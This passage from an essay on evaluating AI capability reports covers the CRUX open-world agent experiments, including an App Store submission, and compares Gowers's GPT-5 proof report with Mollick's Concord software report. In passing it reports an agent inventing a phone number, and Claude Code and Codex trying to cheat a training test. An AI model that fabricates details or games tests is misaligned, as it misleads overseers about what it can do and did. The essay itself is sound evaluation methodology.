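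They also want to give early warning, because something a model can do today with expensive help may soon be cheap and common. After Apple approved their agent's app, they warned the company four weeks before publishing their findings, because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps. They recommend also reporting success rates over many tries, or per dollar spent, where possible.

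The App Store experiment was the first in a series called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which also includes the shadow evaluations of AI research. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed earlier open-world evaluations and found that almost all lacked at least one important element, such as a clear aim, a record of human help, public logs or a full account of the cost. Much of their advice would also improve an anecdotal report.

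Researchers should state what a test is for. In one experiment, AI agents built a compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Admirers saw months of expert work done in days. Critics complained, for instance, that it couldn't compile "hello world", about the simplest program there is, without extra set-up. Both had a point, because no one had specified whether the experiment was meant to test sustained work by agents or to produce a compiler people could rely on.

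**A result can be easier to interpret when the report states which help was allowed and records all of it.** Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it could freely ask for help with obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, but that they would count avoidable requests against it. This made the result easier to interpret, although they suspect it also encouraged the agent to invent a phone number instead of asking for one. In another experiment, described in the essay version of their paper, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both failed on their own and tried to cheat the test, but Claude Code succeeded with human guidance. A report of the guided attempt alone would have exaggerated what the agent could do by itself.

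**Researchers should analyse their logs and release them.** The App Store logs showed that the agent had cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour without anyone asking it to. They also showed that building and submitting the app cost $25 of the roughly $1,000 total, and that nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had approved it. Logs can be far too long for anyone to read in full, so releasing them gives other researchers a chance to find what the first team missed. *Transect* (2026) uses the log of one shadow evaluation to demonstrate software that traces how the research unfolded, what the agent used its computing budget for and how it coordinated its helpers.

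Kapoor and colleagues also recommend rehearsing the test, monitoring the agent as it works and reporting the cost. In their two rehearsals, they found faults in the setup that might otherwise have counted against the agent.

The adviser could adopt the most useful parts of this with very little effort. Before her next memo, she could tell her colleague which task she will give the model and what would count as success, then send him the whole conversation whatever the result. If the model succeeds, he will have evidence that favours the higher rate by 6 to 1.

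### A checklist applied to two reports

Gowers's contribution to OpenAI's collection is a good test of how to read a report, because he describes what went wrong as well as what went right. In 2025, he wanted to know whether a set of functions was compact, meaning roughly that any sequence of them contains a subsequence that approaches a limit in the set. GPT-5 gave him a proof in 22 seconds. He checked it and estimated it had saved him one to three hours.

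One of his research students then noticed that the condition he had given GPT-5 was so strict that only multiples of a single function could meet it. The proof was correct but no use to him. When he asked about a looser condition, GPT-5 gave him a counterexample, which he began to doubt only while writing his account. He needed all the functions to stay under one fixed bell-shaped curve, and those in the counterexample don't, so it doesn't settle his question.

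The table compares his report with Mollick's account of Concord, the research software that Claude Fable 5 built in nine and a half hours.

| Question | Gowers, GPT-5 | Mollick, Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the task fixed beforehand, with every attempt reported? | It arose from his research, but he chose which examples to describe | It arose from his research, but he chose which projects to describe |
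| What did the person contribute? | A precise question and the idea behind it | The problem, the design request and some corrections |
| Who checked the work, and how thoroughly? | Gowers checked the proof, and a student found the fault in the question | Mollick, for an hour |
| What would have happened without the model? | Gowers expected to find the proof himself in one to three hours | Probably no program at all |
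| What might bias the report, and can others check it? | OpenAI published it, but anyone can check the mathematics | Mollick had early access, and checking the software takes expertise |
| Have newer models replaced this one? | Yes | Yes |

Gowers's report is strong evidence that GPT-5 could prove a result of this kind, because he describes the question and method in enough detail for other mathematicians to check. It is weak evidence of speed. One to three hours is about 160 to 490 times as long as 22 seconds, far above the medical threshold, but Gowers no longer needed the answer. The report also doesn't show that GPT-5 outperformed an expert, since he expected to find the proof himself. Its warning about plausible wrong answers may still apply to newer models, but that would have to be tested.

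Mollick's report shows that Fable 5 could turn a broad request into a working program with little help. The report's main weakness is that the checking took only an hour. Before relying on Concord's statistics, a researcher could test it on several sets of ratings for which other software has already calculated rater agreement, and compare the figures.
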